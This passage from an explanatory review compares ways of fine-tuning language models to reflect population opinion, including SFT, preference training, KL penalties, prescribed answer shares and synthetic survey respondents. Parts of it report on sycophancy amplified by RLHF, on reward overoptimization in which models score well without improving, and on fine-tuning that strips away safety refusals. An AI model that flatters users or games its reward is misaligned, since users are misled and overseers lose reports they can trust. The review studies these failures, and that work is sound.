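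Under SFT, the models defaulted to the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. With more training, they also became less able to take the other side on request. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty worsened the loss of steerability. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The ability to take the other side lasted longer in free-form writing, where some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped picking the matching option, but it eventually declined there too.

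The researchers tested whether the models were refusing to be steered or had lost the ability by asking them which option expressed a given view. On most questions where steering failed, the models got this wrong too, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The most heavily trained Llama models scored near zero on both steering and recognition. After brief training to recognise each side, they scored above 90% on both tasks with new questions, but their default answers stayed mostly on the side favoured by the earlier training.

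Such a fast recovery suggests the models still had most of the relevant knowledge. It doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt are worded similarly and the models may have transferred what they learned from one to the other. The default also stays narrow, and changing it requires something like the researchers' stance-distribution matching or a prompt that assigns each simulated resident a view.

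### Further training on varied answers

The training in that experiment was deliberately one-sided, but ordinary instruction tuning can also make models less adaptable. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues tested three model families on tasks that require adapting to examples, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction-tuned versions were less accurate than the pre-trained ones in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On tests of general ability, they did better more often than they did worse.

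Spectrum Tuning is a form of SFT meant to restore this adaptability and variety. Each training sequence is a task description followed by many answers from the same source in random order. For the first answer, the model usually has only the description, so it does best by spreading probability over every answer that fits. For later answers, it can also learn from the earlier ones. The loss counts only the answers, and training goes through the data once to limit memorising.

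The table shows results on tasks not included in training, averaged across the three families. The last column is the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contains only a task description.

| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, from the pre-trained model | 0.069 | 36.7 |
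| Spectrum Tuning, from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 |

The last row is good evidence that a developer can restore much of the distributional match without going back to the pre-trained model. Spectrum Tuning produced the largest number of distinct valid answers even when each model used its best temperature between 0.5 and 10, so changing the temperature alone was not enough to match its gain in variety. Its advantage over the pre-trained models in matching distributions was less consistent, with 10 wins, 10 ties and one loss.

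The main drawback is that the models are less useful as chatbots. When Spectrum tuning was applied to pre-trained models, they did about as well on general tests as before, but worse than the instruction-tuned versions. They also often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for matching distributions.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

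If a researcher only needs a population's average answer, a small survey can correct the model's estimate without changing the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, call this rectification. The model predicts answers for a large group of people who have not replied and for a small group who have. The corrected estimate is

λ × (average prediction for the large group) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) for the small group,

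where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose a model predicts "never" for 2% of both groups, but 10 of the 100 residents who replied said "never". With λ = 1, the estimate is 2% + (10% − 2%) = 10%. The survey alone gives the same figure, so the model adds nothing here. It adds precision only if it can predict which residents will say "never". If it gives everyone the same answer, its predictions cancel out at any λ.

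Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on average calorie intake and two Pew opinion questions, using 100 human answers for each. They generated the predictions in four ways, two by prompting and two by fine-tuning. Without correction, the four average errors ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. The 86% error came from a model fine-tuned on opinion polls, mainly because it badly overestimated calorie intake. With λ chosen to minimise variance, the four errors fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

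The gain over using the human answers alone was much smaller. On average, adding the predictions made 100 human answers as informative as 101 to 107, and in the best case 114. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

Given a fixed number of human answers, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them to correct the model's estimates (rectification) rather than to fine-tune it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which applies the same correction to its own simulated surveys, describes prompting, fine-tuning and rectification as complementary. Rectification corrects one estimate at a time and leaves the generated answers unchanged. If no simulated resident answers "never", the corrected share for that answer can still be right, but researchers will have no simulated resident with that view to ask a follow-up question.

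## Which risks does each approach guard against, and which does it leave?

A model inherits the faults of whatever its training fits it to. Populations hold mistaken and prejudiced views, raters like to hear agreement, reference models have gaps, and developers can choose the wrong shares. Each approach also guards against some risks, so the choice between them depends on which failure would do the most harm in the model's intended use.

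### Matching a population

A model that matches a population's answers preserves minority views and avoids a false consensus. One World Values Survey question illustrates why this matters and why it isn't desirable in every use. Respondents rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always").

Ziaei trained the 70B Tulu model with DPO on other questions from the survey, then asked it this one. The model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. That was right for about 79% of them, which tied for the best accuracy among models with published scores on this question.

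Kenyan respondents' actual answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Together, these figures imply that at least 40% of them chose something other than "never". The model assigned every Kenyan a 1, so its Wasserstein-1 distance for Kenya is 2.44 scale points. The actual averages were 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

Ziaei attributes this to the model having learned the socially desirable answer, which preference training reinforces. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't show that DPO specifically is responsible. GPT-4o also answered "never" for everyone without any training on the survey, and Qwen 3.5 9B still had a dispersion ratio of 1.02 after the same survey DPO. Greedy decoding may also contribute, since "never" is the most common answer overall. However, sampling at temperature 1 barely changed the 70B model's answers across the whole test.

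The uniform answer is a failure if the aim is to simulate the survey. An aid organisation that used the model to plan a campaign against domestic violence would conclude that nobody in Kenya needed persuading. It would also have no simulated respondents to test its messages on.

For advice, the uniform answer is the right one. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband is entitled to beat her, the share of people in her country who think so should not affect the answer. If the model matched the distribution of Kenyan opinion, some of the people who asked would get the answer that the violence could be justified.

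A journalist who asks what Kenyans think needs an accurate description of opinion, which a model can give without changing its own advice. In principle, one model could serve all three users if the prompt makes the task clear and the model can still respond to it. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a randomly drawn person, and not to give the most socially acceptable answer, raised its dispersion ratio on this question only from 0 to 0.37. Drawing answers from its stated percentages raised the ratio much more.

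The other risk of matching a population is that the model repeats popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are now very old, but the reason for the result still applies. Training that rewards a model for predicting what people write also rewards it for predicting their errors.

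A closer match can't remove this risk, so a distributional score is a good way to test a simulator but not a model that people use for facts or advice.

### Training on preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning protects against answers that people recognise as harmful or useless. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Janiak and colleagues' DPO and PPO models complied with only about 2% of one set of harmful prompts.

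Preference-based fine-tuning protects only against faults that raters notice and mark down. A rater can easily see that a reply is rude or off topic, but may not notice that a confident explanation is wrong, or may prefer it because it agrees with them. Training on such preferences can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when they are mistaken.

Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states a belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's replies that endorse it. As the reward starts to influence the model, this share changes at the rate

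p(1 − p) × (average reward of replies that agree − average reward of replies that don't).

Agreement therefore rises whenever agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average, even if nothing in the reward model explicitly favours flattery. A slight bias among raters can create this difference in reward. Suppose a user falsely claims that nobody in town wants the library open on Sundays, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. If raters choose the agreeing reply in 55% of otherwise equal comparisons, the fitted reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. The RLHF optimum then agrees 34% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 0.1.

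The proposed remedy is to find the model closest to the one RLHF would produce, among those that agree with the user no more often than the reference model did. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 brings agreement back to the reference model's 30%, so any sycophancy the reference model already had remains. The penalty also requires a way to recognise prompts where the user is wrong, since agreeing with a correct statement isn't a fault.

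In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more flattering. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Sycophancy is one case of reward overfitting, in which a model learns to score well on the reward model without improving by the standard the reward model was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied reward overfitting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with people would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones.

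The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve,

d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons produced better curves, so training could go further before it did harm.

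DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and two related methods. The fall often started before the end of the first pass through the data.

Amplified majorities are a separate risk, because a small β removes minority answers even when the reward model makes no errors.

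### Staying close to a reference model

A KL penalty limits reward overfitting by penalising the model for making replies that are rare under the reference model more common. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one kind of worthless reply 2 points above every other reply, and the reference model writes such replies one time in a thousand. Their share at the RLHF optimum depends on the penalty's weight, β, as follows.

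| β | Share of worthless replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

The protection almost completely disappears as β falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It is also much weaker if the fault is common in the reference model. If that model writes the worthless replies 10% of the time, they already make up 45% of the tuned model's replies at β = 1.

Gao and colleagues' results give another reason not to expect too much from the penalty. In their experiments, it worked much like stopping training early. The model moved less far from its starting point, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

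The size of the reward model's errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if very large errors are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. In the example above, an error of 20 points instead of 2 would let the worthless replies take over even at β = 1. Kwa et al. looked for such errors in existing reward models and found little sign of them, so the theorem shows what the penalty can't guarantee but doesn't describe what usually happens.

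Keeping a model close to its starting model can also protect safe behaviour during further training. Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, which can undo its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples broke down its refusals. Ordinary instruction data also weakened them, but less.

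*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this fragility to how heavily chat models' safety depends on the first few words of a reply. A reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a reply that begins by agreeing to help often goes on to do so. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of those first words the most.

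They therefore proposed a constrained form of SFT that protects the opening. For each word in an example answer, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability under the original chat model. Ordinary SFT gives every word the same weight in an update. The constrained version multiplies the weight by

2 / (1 + ρˢ),

where s sets the strength of the constraint. The weight is 1 at the start, when ρ is 1, and shrinks as the word becomes more likely than it used to be. Once a word is ten times as likely, its weight is 0.89 with s = 0.1 but only 0.02 with s = 2. The method uses a strong constraint on the first few words and a weak one on the rest. It resembles the clipping in proximal SFT, except that the weight falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold.

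In their tests, models trained this way on harmful examples still refused most harmful requests, while models trained with ordinary SFT complied with most of them. Both performed similarly on harmless tasks. In *Shape it Up!*, Peng and colleagues (2025) later made the protection depend on content instead of position. They use a separate safety classifier to assess each part of a training answer, then train the model to learn the safe parts and suppress the unsafe ones.

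Protecting the opening words could conflict with training on surveys, because a multiple-choice answer is the opening word. If a reference model answers the library question 90/8/2 and is trained on replies that split 60/30/10, ordinary SFT moves it to 60/30/10. The constrained loss moves it only to about 69/24/7 for s = 0.5 and about 80/15/4 for s = 2, where the updates balance out. A developer who wants both safe refusals and accurate shares would do better to constrain the model only on harmful prompts or keep the survey training in a removable set of weights.

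Any such limit also preserves the reference model's faults. If a chat model already answers "never" for every simulated Kenyan, a model kept close to it will do the same. Although "never" is the right answer when giving advice, it is wrong to give it for every respondent when simulating a survey.

### Prescribing the shares

A developer who directly sets the share of replies expressing each view can stop reward training from erasing a view, but may choose the wrong target. An even split between two positions is a natural default for a council chatbot discussing Sunday opening, but it creates false balance on a factual question. Suppose RLHF alone would produce a model that states a falsehood in 1% of replies, and the developer adds an even target with the same weight as the KL penalty. By Dierking and colleagues' formula, the optimal model would state the falsehood in 9% of replies. The method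 doesn't distinguish unpopular opinions from errors, so someone has to decide which questions the target applies to.

People can also manipulate the survey behind a target. Pew Research Center describes how someone could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, which anyone can join, by having five AI bots each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. Pew's own panel allows one account per person and averages fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so a cheat could make about $22 a month. Opt-in surveys also attract bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer properly.

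If bots answering "never" made up 5% of the replies to the library survey, the recorded shares would be about 57/29/15 instead of 60/30/10. Reported support for closing on Sundays would rise by almost half. A model trained on that target would reproduce the inflated share, and so would a model trained with SFT on the same replies.

The damage from such manipulation is limited by the proportion of replies that are fake. If 5% are fake, they can move the shares by at most five percentage points in total variation distance. If a method always gives the most popular answer, the same bots couldn't change its answer in the library town, where "every Sunday" leads by 30 points, but they could reverse it in a town split 52 to 48. Matching shares thus limits how much a small group can gain, but lets it gain something every time.

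Besides exploiting a judge's labelling errors, a model can meet the target with poor arguments, because a share measures only how often a view appears. If raters dislike the view that the library should close, they may prefer a half-hearted defence of it to a strong one. Reward training would then favour weak arguments among the "never" replies. The correction for shares would make those replies more common without improving them, so the minority view would appear in 10% of replies but always be poorly defended.

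### When assistants stand in for the public

These risks already matter in practice because companies and researchers use general-purpose assistants in place of survey respondents. One popular design is the digital twin, a simulation of a particular real person built from information about them.

Early results looked promising. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public data set for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Its developers reported that the twins predicted 72% of held-out answers correctly, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. That rate was therefore about 82%, so the twins came fairly close to matching people's own consistency. But these scores measure individual accuracy, which favours a model that leaves out less common answers.

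Pew Research Center tested whether synthetic surveys made with digital twins could reproduce the results of its high-quality opinion polls. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the study, adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

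Giving each simulated person their group's most likely answer could produce both of those distortions. In the library town, 80% of parents and 40% of pensioners choose "every Sunday", but under this rule every parent and no pensioner would choose it. The real gap of 40 percentage points would become 100, and each group would look unanimous. Either overconfident training or greedy decoding could cause this.

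In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) asked three leading models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto compared the models' answers with those groups' answers in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics including health, crime, technology and values. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

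Beating the overall average is harder than it looks, even though the average contains no information about any group, because a model has to get both the direction and the size of the differences roughly right. In the library town, 60% of all residents choose "every Sunday", compared with 80% of parents and 40% of pensioners. Predicting 60% for both groups is wrong by 20 points for each. A model that correctly predicts that parents are keener, but doubles the gap to give 100% and 20%, is wrong by the same amount.

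Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On specific questions, they removed real differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. A health department relying on them could overestimate how much groups' attitudes differ and miss that poorer residents struggle to see a doctor.

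The errors don't all run in one direction in commercial tests either. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports tests of a system of simulated people called THESEUS. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but it gives the size of the errors:

| What THESEUS estimated | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 1.8 |
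| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| All respondents | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Newer or lower-profile questions | Up to 12.8 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

The system did well on the two questions that pollsters ask constantly, where a model could have learned the answer from published polls. Unlike Pew's simulated respondents, it pulled every party toward an even split. Overstating a policy's support among its opponents partly offsets understating it among its supporters, which helps explain why the error for all respondents was smaller than the error for any party. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected if the error comes from the model rather than the sampling.

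Synthetic respondents did less badly at predicting real elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions for 14 races with the results. For the margin between the two parties, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. With only 14 races, the difference could partly be luck. Elections are also among the most heavily polled subjects, so the result is a poor guide to how synthetic respondents would do on an obscure local question.

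The Pew study and Ratto's are good evidence that current assistants are unreliable stand-ins for the public, particularly for disadvantaged groups. They can't show whether preference training made these errors worse, or whether SFT on survey data would have fixed them, because commercial assistants differ in their original training text, their fine-tuning and much else. The results also depend on how researchers describe each person and extract an answer.

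### The approaches side by side

The table assumes that each approach works as intended, so the last column lists risks that remain even then. Developers can combine approaches, for example by fitting a model to a survey and then applying RLHF with a strong KL penalty.

| Approach | What it is fitted to | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a representative survey | The answers a population gives | Erased minorities and false consensus | Popular errors and prejudice, harmful advice, fake or careless respondents |
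| Preference-based fine-tuning | Raters' judgments of which answer is better | Answers that raters recognise as harmful or unhelpful | Sycophancy, reward overfitting, amplified majorities |
| Staying close to a reference model | The behaviour of an earlier model | Moderate reward errors, loss of safe behaviour in later training | The reference model's own faults, resistance to changes the developer wants |
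| Prescribed shares | A mix of answers that the developer chooses or measures | Views that reward training would otherwise push out | Wrong or manipulated targets, labelling errors, weak arguments for unpopular views |
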